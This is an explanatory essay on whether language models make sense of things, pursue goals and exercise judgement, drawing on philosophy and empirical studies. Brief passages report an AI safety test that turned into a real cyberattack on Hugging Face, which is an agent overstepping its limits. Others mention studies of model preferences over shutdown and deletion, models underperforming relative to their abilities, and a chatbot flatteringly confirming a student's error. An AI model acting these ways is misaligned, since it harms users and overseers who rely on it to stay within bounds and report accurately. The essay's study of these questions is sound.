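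The ChatGPT answer they analyse in detail shows how a fluent explanation can go wrong. The wall's push on a rider depends on the drum's radius and how fast it spins, but ChatGPT used a push equal to the rider's weight, which would mean the spinning makes no difference. With the problem's numbers, friction can hold up at most 0.2 × 3² × 4.6, or about 8.3 newtons for each kilogram of rider, while gravity pulls down with 9.8, so every rider slides, whatever their weight. ChatGPT was right that a 160 kg rider would probably slide, but it gave the wrong reason.

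The comparison was not quite fair, because the students talked while they worked and ChatGPT produced finished text. The researchers counted pauses as one sign that a student had noticed a gap, and written text has no pauses. The model is also several generations old, and today's leading models solve much harder physics problems.

Reasoning models write things like "Wait, let's reevaluate" halfway through a problem, which looks like noticing a gap. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) studied such shifts in open-weight Qwen2.5 and Llama models. The shifts were rare and usually went with lower accuracy, so the words alone are poor evidence of insight. But lower accuracy does not rule out sense-making, since Joshua noticed his gap and never solved the problem. Models are also poor at imitating someone who is stuck. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) compared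 model-written reasoning with what real students said and found the models' reasoning too coherent, wordy and confident.

Whether a model could meet the educators' definition depends partly on what Odden and Russ mean by a "perceived" gap. If perceiving a gap means consciously feeling puzzled, we would first have to know whether models feel anything. If it means detecting a conflict and acting on it, then a model makes sense of something whenever it drafts an explanation, finds that it contradicts a known fact and replaces it for that reason. The model will usually retain nothing from this in its next conversation, but students also forget things they have worked out. Nothing in the definition itself excludes models, and the tests of understanding discussed later bear on how often they really work this way.

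### Making sense as a living thing

Most enactive philosophers do mean to exclude them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the original form of enactivism to Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch, and names Thompson and Ezequiel Di Paolo among those who have developed it since.

Enactivists start with the cell. As the Mind & Life Institute explains, chemical reactions inside a cell produce its membrane, and the membrane provides the conditions the reactions need to continue. Varela and the biologist Humberto Maturana called this circular self-production "autopoiesis". A cell that stops producing itself falls apart, so some things around it are good for it and others are bad. Sugar, for example, is food only for an organism that needs to eat it, such as a bacterium. When the bacterium swims towards sugar, it responds to it as food, and enactivists already count this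 as sense-making. Di Paolo adds that the organism must be able to adjust its behaviour as its conditions get better or worse.

Applied to language models, the argument goes:

1. Only a being that maintains itself, and so has something at stake, can make sense of anything.
2. Language models are not such beings.
3. So language models cannot make sense of anything.

The second premise is hard to dispute for today's models. A model's weights can sit on a disk for years without anyone using them. Engineers supply electricity and replace broken chips. A company may withdraw a model that answers badly, but the model doesn't have to keep rebuilding itself as a cell does.

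Functionalists reject the first premise. They define a mental process by its causes and effects, not by what it is made of. If making sense of the seasons means detecting a conflict, trying out explanations and keeping one that fits, then anything that does this makes sense of the seasons, whether or not it can die. Predators may explain why some animals began to run, but a robot with no predators can run too. Similarly, the need to stay alive may explain why animals began to make sense of things, but on this view sense-making doesn't require it.

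An enactivist can reply that the student's puzzlement is part of a life that can go well or badly. She may be curious, want to pass the exam, or dislike being wrong in front of her friends. The model is no better or worse off if it wrongly attributes the seasons to the Earth's distance from the sun. The people who trained it or use it decide what counts as a good answer.

This seems right about today's models, but it is mostly about caring. One student may work out the seasons because she loves astronomy, and another because her parents are paying her. The second might not care about the seasons and could still explain them just as well. The enactivist would have to show that having nothing at all at stake harms the explaining itself, and not only the reasons for doing it.

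Thompson's broader view of life and mind is not quite enough to exclude language models. Wheeler (2011), in *Mind in Life or Life in Mind?*, quotes his thesis that "life and mind share a set of basic organizational principles". A functionalist could agree, since the same organisation can often be built from other materials. Thompson needs the stronger claim that only living things can have the relevant organisation.

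*Sense-Making Reconsidered* describes a dilemma that the fluency of current models creates for enactivists. Many had held that nothing could use language this well without the meaningful perspective of a living being. So either models make sense of things without being alive, or using language well does not require sense-making. The paper accepts the first option and calls models a new, non-biological kind of sense-maker. It warns that the second could undermine the enactive view that human thinking is bound up with lived experience.

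That worry looks exaggerated. Aeroplanes fly without flapping, but that doesn't show that flapping is unimportant to birds. People may draw on lived experience when they use language, even if a machine can produce similar text in another way. Birhane and McGann (2024) offer enactivists a different response, which is to deny that models have mastered language. They argue that the more sensational claims about models wrongly assume that a language is a complete thing and that data can capture all of it. For example, a conversation between two friends involves much more than its transcript. They are right to warn that text leaves things out, but a model can explain the seasons well enough in text alone.

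Neither definition of sense-making makes it distinctively human. Enactivists credit bacteria with it, and the educators' definition does not exclude machines. Someone could combine the two and say that only people build explanations that matter to them because of the lives they lead. That may well be true for now, but it is a difference in what matters to people and models, and showing that models can't explain would take a separate argument. A teacher doesn't have to settle this before asking a student to make sense of the seasons, because the student is the one who is supposed to understand them.

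### Solving a problem and understanding it

In 2026 professional mathematicians were in much the same position as students whose homework a machine can do. On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). According to *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* (Howlett, 2026), AI had solved one of the subject's biggest open problems a week earlier.

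The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. A proxy is something we measure because it usually goes along with what we want. In the past, the solution to a famous problem was a sure sign that somebody had a new idea. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the idea, until a student could learn it from a textbook. The medallists fear that AI will produce true statements too quickly for any of this to happen. They also point out that teachers often set problems mainly to develop students' skills.

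Mathematicians had this thought before AI could solve such problems. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quotes the late Bill Thurston, who said that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge announced an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. De Toffoli and Duede go further than Thurston in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* and deny that it counts as a proof, because they think a proof has to give people insight and understanding. It seems clearer to say that a proof can establish that something is true before anyone sees why.

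Timothy Gowers, himself a Fields medallist, says in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026) that some mathematicians mainly want to understand, and solve problems as a means to that, while others, including him, mainly want to solve problems and see understanding as the means. He doesn't want to tell the second group that they have the wrong temperament. This is a good objection to ranking the two goals for everybody, but it doesn't address the medallists' worry about students.

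M. Levent Doğan gives a better reply in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), on the blog Proofs and Prompts. He agrees that understanding matters more than results, but asks why we should expect AI to become extremely good at proving theorems and stay limited at everything else. If models can find a proof, they may also be able to simplify it, connect it to older work and explain it to a graduate student. Some mathematicians already use models this way. Idrissi (2026) writes in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* that he asks them to explain mathematics he doesn't know. When an argument looks promising, he has other models check it for errors before he reads it critically himself.

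In the same post, Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, notes that mathematicians have always built on theorems they haven't fully digested. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for example, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb.

Doğan's reply weakens the prediction that machine-made theorems will accumulate without anyone to explain them. It is a weaker answer to the concern about training, because an explanation helps only those who work through it. András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, argues in *AI and Mathematics* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that we should preserve people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, but should not leave problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working.

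A story Gowers tells about his childhood supports this. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with the case of cubes. He wrote down the differences between successive cubes (1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 give 7, 19, 37 and 61), then the differences between those (12, 18 and 24), and saw that they went up by 6 each time. He later found that fourth and fifth powers also eventually give a constant difference. None of this proved the theorem, but when his teachers reached difference sequences, he understood them much better than he otherwise would have. Gowers didn't know that Euler had settled the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier, so the existing proof didn't keep him from exploring the problem himself. An 11-year-old who wants the same experience today has to decide not to ask a chatbot.

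## Intentional goal pursuit: whose aims guide the work

An 11-year-old who decides to attempt Fermat's Last Theorem without a chatbot has formed an intention, which is a commitment to a goal that guides what she plans and does. If she also believes the theorem is true, her belief has intentionality because it is about the theorem, but it doesn't commit her to doing anything.

Zhu and colleagues deny that language models have either intentionality or personal goals. These are separate claims, because something can have intentionality, meaning that it is about the world, without having goals. If models have no goals, a student has to supply the purpose of the work herself.

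### What it takes to intend something

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that an action is intentional if we can ask the person "Why?" and expect a reason. Zhang and Varshney (2025), in *Conceptualizing Agency*, illustrate this with a man sketching a robot. He is moving his pencil to draw a robot, and he is drawing a robot because he is enthusiastic about people working with AI. He knows what he is doing and why without watching his hand. Anscombe called this kind of knowledge, which we have without observing ourselves, "practical knowledge".

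Her best-known example is a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If butter is on the list and the man picks up margarine, the mistake is in what he did. If the detective writes "butter" when the man has bought margarine, the mistake is in the record. An intention is like the shopping list, because we correct a mismatch by changing what we do.

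Zhang and Varshney then imagine that the man has an AI tool draw the robot's arm. If someone asks why he shaded it that way, he can only say that the AI did it, so he has lost some practical knowledge. Similarly, the history student knows why she asked for a paragraph on women's work, but if it opens with the Statute of Labourers, a 1351 law meant to hold down wages, she may not know why.

The student is still writing an essay on purpose. Anscombe held that the same action can be intentional under one description and not under another. The student intends to write about the plague, but she doesn't intend to open a paragraph with a statute, because the model made that choice. As the model makes more of these choices, she loses more of her practical knowledge of what she is doing.

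Zhang and Varshney accept that people lose some practical knowledge even when they work with each other. A sailor hauling a rope may not know the plan, but he can rely on a captain who does. They think an AI system can't play the captain's part because it isn't conscious, though they assume this more than they argue for it. A simpler worry, which doesn't depend on consciousness, is that when the student asks the model why it mentioned the statute, its answer may not be the real explanation.

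The American philosopher Michael Bratman was more interested in how intentions work over time, and in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) he argued that an intention is more than a strong desire. The student can want both to finish her essay tonight and to go to a party, but if she can't do both, she can't sensibly intend both. Once she intends to finish the essay, she stops considering the party, works out that she has to reach the library before it closes, and turns down anything that conflicts with her plan. She can leave details of the plan for later. She should reconsider it if she falls ill, but not every time she gets a message.

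The psychologist Albert Bandura's account is the closest of the three to classroom research. *Distributed agency in AI-assisted L2 writing* (Chen and Liu, 2026) sets out his four features of agency. The first is, confusingly, called "intentionality", by which Bandura means forming intentions and plans for carrying them out. The second, forethought, is anticipating an action's consequences. Self-reactiveness is monitoring one's progress and adjusting, and self-reflectiveness is consciously examining one's own thoughts and actions. For example, the history student might decide to write about wages, foresee that her tutor will ask about rents, notice that a paragraph has drifted into Italian painting and cut it. If she then wonders whether she let the model write the draft because she doubted her own prose, she is being self-reflective.

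### The argument that a model's aims are borrowed

A common argument says that models can't intend anything in these ways because they have no goals of their own:

1. A system has goals of its own only if it wants something or has something at stake.
2. A language model wants nothing and has nothing at stake. Its developers choose what training rewards, and its users choose the task.
3. So a language model has no goals of its own, and it borrows its apparent aims from people.

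The philosopher Tom Cochrane defends a version of this in Information Age's *Do AI agents have minds?* (2026). He points out that a thermostat regulates temperature without having the goal of doing so. He says that to count a program as an agent, we would have to be convinced that no human needs to stand behind its goals. He accepts that AI agents come up with complex and unexpected sub-goals, and links to an account of an OpenAI safety test that became a real cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. But he thinks such sub-goals are meaningless without the aims that people set, just as a footballer's sub-goal of running past a defender makes no sense unless she is trying to score.

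The football example shows that sub-goals depend on larger goals, but it doesn't show that the larger goal has to start with the player. Her father may have pushed her into the sport, and she may now play only for the money, but she is still trying to score. Cochrane could reply that she cares about the money or about her father. He thinks that genuine agents have goals in order to promote what they care about, and that caring grows out of the work living things do to stay alive. So his argument depends on caring, which today's models seem to lack. As with sense-making, though, saying that models don't care about a goal is different from saying that they can't pursue it.

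Developers choose what training rewards, as the second premise says, but that choice doesn't determine what the trained model will do. To assume that it does is to repeat the redescription fallacy. The people running a safety test may have given an agent its initial aim, but it is hard to describe an unexpected attack on another company's platform as an aim they gave it.

People's goals also come partly from outside. Evolution made us hungry, parents and schools gave us many of our ambitions, and the history student's tutor set her essay question. If every goal with an outside cause were borrowed, people would have very few goals of their own.

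The argument is stronger when it is about what someone can do with a goal once she has it. The student can decide that the question is badly put, argue with her tutor, or leave university and become a carpenter. A model can also object to a question or decline a task, but its developers trained that behaviour and can train it away. It also does nothing between requests, whereas the student still wants her degree while she is asleep. These differences may shrink as developers build agents that run longer and keep notes.

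Shea (2026), in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, reaches a similar conclusion without claiming that only living things can have their own purposes. He argues that AI agents act for purposes that people impose on them, even when they start pursuing goals their makers didn't want. Living things have purposes of their own, which arise in nature together with goal-directed behaviour, and current AI has no counterpart to this. Shea sees "tiny hints" that AI systems could develop in the same direction, and suggests that we could choose to keep them as tools instead. Allowing for this possibility makes his argument more plausible, but it also means that its conclusion might stop being true.

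### The case for beliefs, desires and intentions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett would have objected to the first premise. He said that we take the "intentional stance" towards something when we predict its behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. Predicting a chess computer's moves is much easier if we assume that it wants to win than if we trace its circuits. On his view, if this strategy works reliably and nothing simpler works as well, the computer has goals in the only sense that matters, even if it doesn't care about chess.

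Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further. As Millière and Buckner explain, they start from the everyday observation that chatbots answer questions. If answering a question requires beliefs and intentions, then chatbots have those too. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, reply that people tend to attribute minds to anything that talks, as users did with ELIZA, an early and very simple chatbot. A chatbot that keeps up a sensible conversation for longer may just produce a stronger version of the same illusion. Freire and colleagues prefer the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues specified goals with some autonomy while people still set its objectives and limits.

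In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) test models against existing theories of the mind instead of relying on how we talk about chatbots. They ask whether models have internal states that represent the world and stable dispositions to act. They think a system needs both in order to have beliefs, desires and intentions.

Goldstein and Levinstein use five conditions for representation, drawn from different theories. A system's internal states should carry information about the world, affect what the system does, support sensible reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and come from a selection process, such as evolution or training. Part of the evidence they cite comes from a model that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The researchers could tell from the model's internal states whether each square was black, white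 or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models satisfy all five conditions.

Goldstein and Levinstein are much less sure about action. In one study they cite, models played the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. An older ChatGPT model that had already played the responder made higher offers when it later proposed. They find coding agents more striking. These agents break a large task into smaller ones, write a plan, run tests and try something else when the plan fails. It is natural to say that such an agent believes something about the code, wants to satisfy the user and intends to follow its plan. Bratman's account also fits quite well, at least within a single session.

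However, the user sets the agent's goal. Goldstein and Levinstein also note that current agents begin each session without lasting memories. An agent's behaviour may also come from a mix of training, system instructions and user requests, with no order of priority among them. They consider instability the most serious threat, because a small change in wording can make a model behave very differently, so it is hard to see all its behaviour as serving one goal.

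They suggest two possible replies. Each conversation might produce a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a good poem. Or the model might have one stable goal across all conversations, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes say things it doesn't believe. The first reply seems more useful for a student, who only needs to know what the model is doing in her conversation. The second could explain almost any answer, so it would need independent evidence.

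Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that models represent the world, but leave open whether they have the dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require.

### How steadily models pursue goals

Experiments can help with the open part of that question. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate a model's effort from its ability. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's resources and abilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it like this:

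$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{\text{actual score} - \text{random score}}{\text{score with full use of its abilities} - \text{random score}}$$

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Picking blocks at random gives an average height of 15 cm. The model could reach 18 cm if it fully used its abilities, but it reaches 17 cm. Its goal-directedness is (17 − 15)/(18 − 15), or about 0.67. A model that is bad at measuring can still score 1 if it fully uses the abilities it has.

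The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a simulated world with three to five blocks. The measurements were noisy, so a model had to measure each block several times to estimate its height reliably. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements, but then measured each block only once and built poor towers. When the researchers told a model to "really go for it", it did better, but still fell short of what it could do.

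Most of the models were not fully goal-directed, although those that did well on one task tended to do well on others. The models date from early 2025 or before, so we can learn little from the scores about today's models. Everitt and colleagues also point out that they measured only how well models pursued the goal in the prompt. Training might have given the models a competing goal, such as keeping answers short, just as a person who has to be home by six might stop measuring early.

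In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a goal square on a grid. When a locked door blocked the route, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its moves off the best route were towards the key. So the model could pursue a sub-goal to reach a larger goal, but sometimes pursued the sub-goal when it was no longer needed. Mirroring or rotating the grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model wasn't just following a habit such as moving right.

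Arghal and colleagues also examined the model's internal states and found a rough map of the grid and traces of plans several moves ahead. After the model had reasoned in writing, these states contained less about the longer plan and more about the next move. This is some evidence of planning, but hardly any evidence of the settled commitment that Bratman had in mind.

Other researchers have studied whether a model's preferences fit together. *Representation and Agency* (Shea, 2026) explains that this matters because a system becomes more of an agent as it gets better at keeping its representations consistent and directing its behaviour towards a unified purpose. The main evidence that models have such unity comes from Mazeika and colleagues (2025), who asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026)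 reports that these choices were highly coherent, and more so in larger models.

Later tests have been less favourable. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) gave eight models trade-offs involving outcomes such as shutdown, deletion and loss of computing power. They found meaningful coherence in only five of the 48 combinations of model and trade-off type, and no detectable trade-off in 26.

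In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) used outcomes from Mazeika's list but varied how good or bad they were. For example, a model that prefers a clean river to a new library should also prefer an even cleaner river to the same library. They made 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of an outcome from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 other outcomes. This gave 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the model chose the seven versions over one other outcome. A curve passed if the model chose each version at least as often as any worse one.

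| Model | Curves that passed without reasoning | Curves that passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The test is strict because one small dip fails the whole curve. Even so, the largest model was less coherent than the mid-sized one, which counts against the idea that coherence simply grows with size. Reasoning helped all three models.

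Trhlik and colleagues tested whether models choose differently depending on the task. Five models made more than 1.2 million choices, either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. A model's ranking of 15 countries differed significantly between two contexts in 37% of comparisons. The rate at which models would trade one outcome for another, such as lives in different regions, also changed with context, by a median factor of 2.47. Their broad priorities across different kinds of outcome mostly stayed the same.

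These shifts don't prove that a model has no preferences, since a human ghostwriter would also express different preferences in a news article and a Reddit post. But the ghostwriter can usually tell us what she prefers, while it is unclear which context, if any, would show us what a model prefers. Trhlik and colleagues found that the preferences expressed with no context were another distinct set, not an average of the others.

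Intentions also require some steadiness over time. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports that Qwen3 models lacked the stable preferences people typically show when choosing between smaller rewards now and larger ones later.

These experiments suggest that models can pursue a goal through several steps, sometimes very well, but they show little sign of a steady set of aims that models carry from task to task. Greater stability wouldn't prove that the aims were the models' own, since a thermostat also keeps to a steady target that a person has set.

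### Which decisions students keep

A student working with a model can keep or hand over decisions about what the goal is, how to reach it, whether the work is going wrong and when to stop. Chen and Liu followed 13 English majors at a Taiwanese university through a year-long writing course. They collected the students' drafts of six assignments, conversations with ChatGPT and written reflections.

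Most of the students described made at least part of the first decision, the choice of topic, themselves. Jack chose a topic that interested him, then asked ChatGPT whether it was controversial enough for an argumentative essay. May knew only that she was interested in AI and game design, so she asked for possible topics, picked one she liked and asked about both sides of it before deciding. Vivian started with "ChatGPT and college students" and got a list of topics sorted by theme. All three began with an interest, but May and Vivian relied on the model to turn theirs into a workable essay topic.

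Ben and Ko handed over more of the planning. Ben asked for an outline when he didn't know how to start and for the next step when he was stuck, which he said helped him avoid procrastinating. Ko had ChatGPT compare her sources in a table, which she used to plan her literature review. She still set the direction herself, whereas a student who always asks for the next step may never practise working out what to do next.

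A model that tends to agree is less help to a learner in noticing failure. Esther asked ChatGPT whether her introduction followed the CARS model, a standard pattern for opening a research paper. ChatGPT said it did and gave a supporting analysis, but her teacher found that it didn't. Esther was right to check, but the answer left her more confident in a mistake.

Dai and Lai (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework of Student Agency in AI-Assisted Learning*, found more active correction among 26 students at an Australian university. Each student submitted at least five conversations with AI tools and then talked the researchers through selected moments in an interview of up to two hours. The students started and redirected conversations, changed their prompts after poor answers, were selective about what they adopted, looked for help elsewhere and reflected on what they were learning. They moved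 back and forth between these activities.

Both studies probably make students look more in charge than they usually are. Dai and Lai recruited people who had used AI daily for at least four months and, for the interviews, picked out moments that might show agency. In Taiwan, the teacher read the conversations as part of grading and based the reflection questions on Bandura's four features of agency. Chen and Liu also assumed that people initiate and direct the work, so their study can't count as independent evidence that they do. It does show in detail how students can keep control of the goal while handing over much of the plan to AI.

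Deciding when to stop is the hardest of these decisions to study from a conversation log, because the log ends the same way whether the student was satisfied or just tired. The decision also depends on the student's goal. The history student stopped when she had an essay that would get a good mark, but she would have had a reason to keep going if she had wanted to understand why wages rose after the plague.

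## Contextual judgement: deciding what matters in a particular case

Contextual judgement means deciding what matters and what to do in a particular case when no rule gives the answer. Teachers need it many times a day. Students need it too, because even one who knows what she wants from an essay has to decide whether another hour on it is worth more than an hour's sleep.

Suppose ten-year-old Hannah is adding fractions at the board and writes 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. She has added the tops and the bottoms. Her teacher could correct her now, or let her go on to the next sum, 1/2 + 1/2, where her method gives 2/4. Hannah knows that two halves make a whole pizza, so she might well see the problem herself and remember it for longer. But the lesson ends in four minutes, half the class is copying from the board, and last week Hannah cried when she got something wrong in public. "Correct mistakes promptly"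 and "let pupils find their own mistakes" are both good advice, but the teacher can't follow both here.

### Practical wisdom, calculation and reckoning

Aristotle called the ability to decide such cases well *phronesis*, or practical wisdom. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he says that it deals with particular things as well as general truths. Someone who knows that light meat is easy to digest, but not which meats are light, is less likely to help a sick person than someone who knows only that chicken is healthy. Aristotle thought that we learn about particulars from experience, so a young person can be good at geometry without having practical wisdom. He also distinguished practical wisdom from cleverness, which is skill at reaching any goal, good or bad. A teacher who humiliates students to keep her class quiet lacks practical wisdom, even if she is clever.

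Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, contrasted judgement with calculation in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He thought a program can decide something by calculating, but choosing takes judgement, which draws on a human life. He reports that John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, once asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and answered "Nothing". Weizenbaum was mainly concerned with what computers ought to do. He thought that even if a computer could reach the same verdicts as a judge, we shouldn't let it, because it would reach them on the wrong basis.

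In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith uses "reckoning" for the kind of calculation that computers do extremely well. He thinks judgement also requires commitment to the world itself, not just to a description of it. Hannah's school records might describe her as "weak at fractions". A system that reckons can work out what usually helps pupils with that label, but a teacher with judgement cares whether the label is true of Hannah and drops it if it isn't.

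Aristotle, Weizenbaum and Smith each require more of judgement than a good decision: Aristotle requires good aims, Weizenbaum human experience, and Smith care. But a bored teacher who only wants to go home might still make the right decision about Hannah. Today's models probably don't meet Smith's requirement, but that doesn't tell us how good their decisions are, which researchers can test.

### Seven fault lines and Epistemia

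Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Matjaž Perc deny that models judge at all. In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, they divide human judgement into seven stages and compare each with what a model does at that stage. They find a deep difference, which they call a "fault line", at every stage. The classroom examples below are added for illustration.

| Stage of human judgement | In Hannah's lesson | What they say a model does | Fault line |
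|---|---|---|---|
| Taking in sensory and social information | The teacher hears Hannah hesitate | Receives text | Grounding |
| Parsing the situation | She sees a nervous child as well as a wrong sum | Splits the text into tokens | Parsing |
| Using memory, intuitions and concepts | She remembers last week's tears | Matches patterns among words | Experience |
| Emotion, motivation and goals | She wants Hannah to enjoy maths | Computes statistics, with no aims | Motivation |
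| Reasoning | She works out what the next sum will reveal | Relies on correlations in text | Causality |
| Checking one's own confidence | She wonders whether she has misread Hannah | Answers regardless | Metacognition |
| Judging by one's values | She puts Hannah's confidence before the timetable | Predicts likely words | Value |

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc describe a model's answer as a random walk from token to token that takes likely steps more often. The same process produces true and false sentences, so they regard false ones as normal output rather than malfunctions. In their view, bigger models and tools such as web search make the answers more convincing but do not turn the process into judgement.

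They worry most about what this does to the people who read the answers. They use "Epistemia" for the condition in which "linguistic plausibility substitutes for epistemic evaluation". Suppose a trainee asks a chatbot what to do about Hannah and reads that pupils benefit from discovering their own errors in a supportive environment. This sounds right, so she may feel she has made a decision without asking whether today's classroom is a supportive environment for Hannah. It would still be Epistemia if letting the error run turned out well, because she would have skipped the evaluation either way.

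This describes a real danger well, and it applies equally to the history student who approved a paragraph because it read well. The seven-stage comparison is less convincing. For example, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc say that a model reading a transcript may treat the threat "say that again and see what happens" as neutral, whereas a person would hear the tension in the speaker's voice. But a person with only the transcript wouldn't hear it either. The random-walk description also repeats the redescription fallacy, because it leaves out what a model computes before producing each token, such as the Othello model's record of the board.

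Federico Cabitza and Gianluca Colombo make a broader objection in *Beyond Epistemia*, published in July 2026. They accept the warning about plausible answers but think the comparison between people and models is lopsided. The person has a body, a history, colleagues and institutions that catch her mistakes, while the model is cut off from its users, its tools and the organisation that runs it. They also point out that people often reason from correlations, express too much confidence and fail to suspend judgement when they should.

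Cabitza and Colombo would rather assess the whole practice in which people use a model. They compare two doctors. One asks a general chatbot a question and reads the answer. The other uses the same model in a system that shows the relevant passages of a clinical guideline, keeps them separate from the model's summary, points out conflicts between sources and makes her sign off on each claim before it enters the patient's record. The second doctor is much better placed to catch a mistake.

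They are right that the second arrangement is better, and a theory limited to the model's internal workings can't easily explain why. But the arrangement's designers still need to know how good the model's contribution is, because that determines how much the doctor has to check. A teacher with four minutes left also has no time for an elaborate practice and has to rely on her own judgement.

### How people and models judged news sites

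In the best-known experiment behind the idea of Epistemia, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (*The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, 2025) gave six models the homepage text of 2,286 news sites and asked whether each site was reliable. They compared the answers with ratings from NewsGuard, a company whose staff assess sites against published standards.

The models recognised between 85% and 97% of the sites that NewsGuard considers unreliable. They were less accurate about reliable sites, and two of the models wrongly rejected about a third of them. The models were also more likely to reject reliable sites that leaned right. Loru and colleagues think the models had probably learned to associate some political vocabulary with misinformation, and don't read the pattern as a partisan preference. Some other mistakes may have come from missing information, because a homepage may not show who owns a site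 or how it corrects errors.

The models did nearly as well when they saw only a site's web address. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Gemini scored 0.86 with the homepage and 0.78 without it, and GPT-4o mini scored 0.79 and 0.77. This suggests that they relied heavily on what they had learned about each site in training. People also do this when they judge a newspaper by its reputation without reading the front page. Researchers could test whether a model also evaluates what it reads by putting an invented story under a trusted newspaper's address and checking whether the rating falls.

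Loru and colleagues then had 50 people and a group of agents running on Gemini follow the same procedure. Each chose five of six criteria, ranked them, looked at the homepage and up to two articles, and gave a verdict. Both people and agents usually put factual accuracy first. The agents also gave a high rank to disclosure of the site's ownership and funding, which people often put last. People cared more about writing style and emotional language.

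On the 27 Italian sites that both groups assessed, the agents identified every unreliable site but again rejected many reliable ones. The people were about as likely to trust a site that NewsGuard rated unreliable as one it rated reliable.

Loru and colleagues interpret the difference in criteria as a difference between people's contextual reasoning and models' statistical associations. A Scientific American article about the work goes further and says that models cannot do what a person does when she asks whether a claimed event could realistically have happened. The experiment shows that people and models favoured different criteria, but it doesn't establish the reasoning behind those choices, which the researchers inferred. The agents' interest in ownership is also closer to what professional fact-checkers do, which suggests that the people didn't show much judgement in choosing their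 criteria.

### Whether models can tell when they don't know

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc write that models "lack metacognition entirely", meaning that models cannot monitor their own thinking, for example by noticing that they are unsure. They add that a person can decline to judge, but a model has to produce something. A model will respond to a question with some text, but that text can be "I don't know". Quattrociocchi and colleagues anticipate this reply and say that such phrases are only words, with no internal signal of confidence behind them.

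If that were right, a model would be as likely to decline a question it could answer correctly as one it would get wrong. OpenAI published figures on this in 2025 alongside *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues). On a test of short factual questions, the older model o4-mini declined 1%, got 24% right and 75% wrong, while GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and 26% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini was therefore right on 46% of the questions it attempted (22 of every 48). If it had declined questions at random, we would expect that figure to be close to o4-mini's 24%.

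Kalai, Nachum and colleagues blame much of the guessing on how developers mark tests. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and a blank earn nothing, it always pays to guess. They suggest telling the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 75% confident, and taking away points for mistakes. If the confidence threshold is t, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, so a model with a probability p of being right expects to score

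$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points, so a model that is 60% sure will score better on average by leaving the question blank. Models therefore have a habit of always answering partly because developers reward it, and developers could stop rewarding it.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) looked for the internal signal itself, and found that Claude 3.5 Haiku had features that made it decline to answer by default and others that responded to familiar names and switched the refusal off. The model said basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, and declined to answer when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented person. When the researchers artificially turned on the familiar-name features, it said that Batkin plays chess. This suggests that such monitoring,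 which is crude, can fail when a model recognises a name and starts answering although it knows nothing else about the person.

Other results are less favourable to models. *AbstentionBench* (2025), by Kirichenko and colleagues, tested 20 models on questions they should decline to answer, such as ones with false premises or missing information. Training models to reason made them 24% worse at abstaining on average. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey planted a concept in a model's internal states and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept only about 20% of the time, even in the best conditions.

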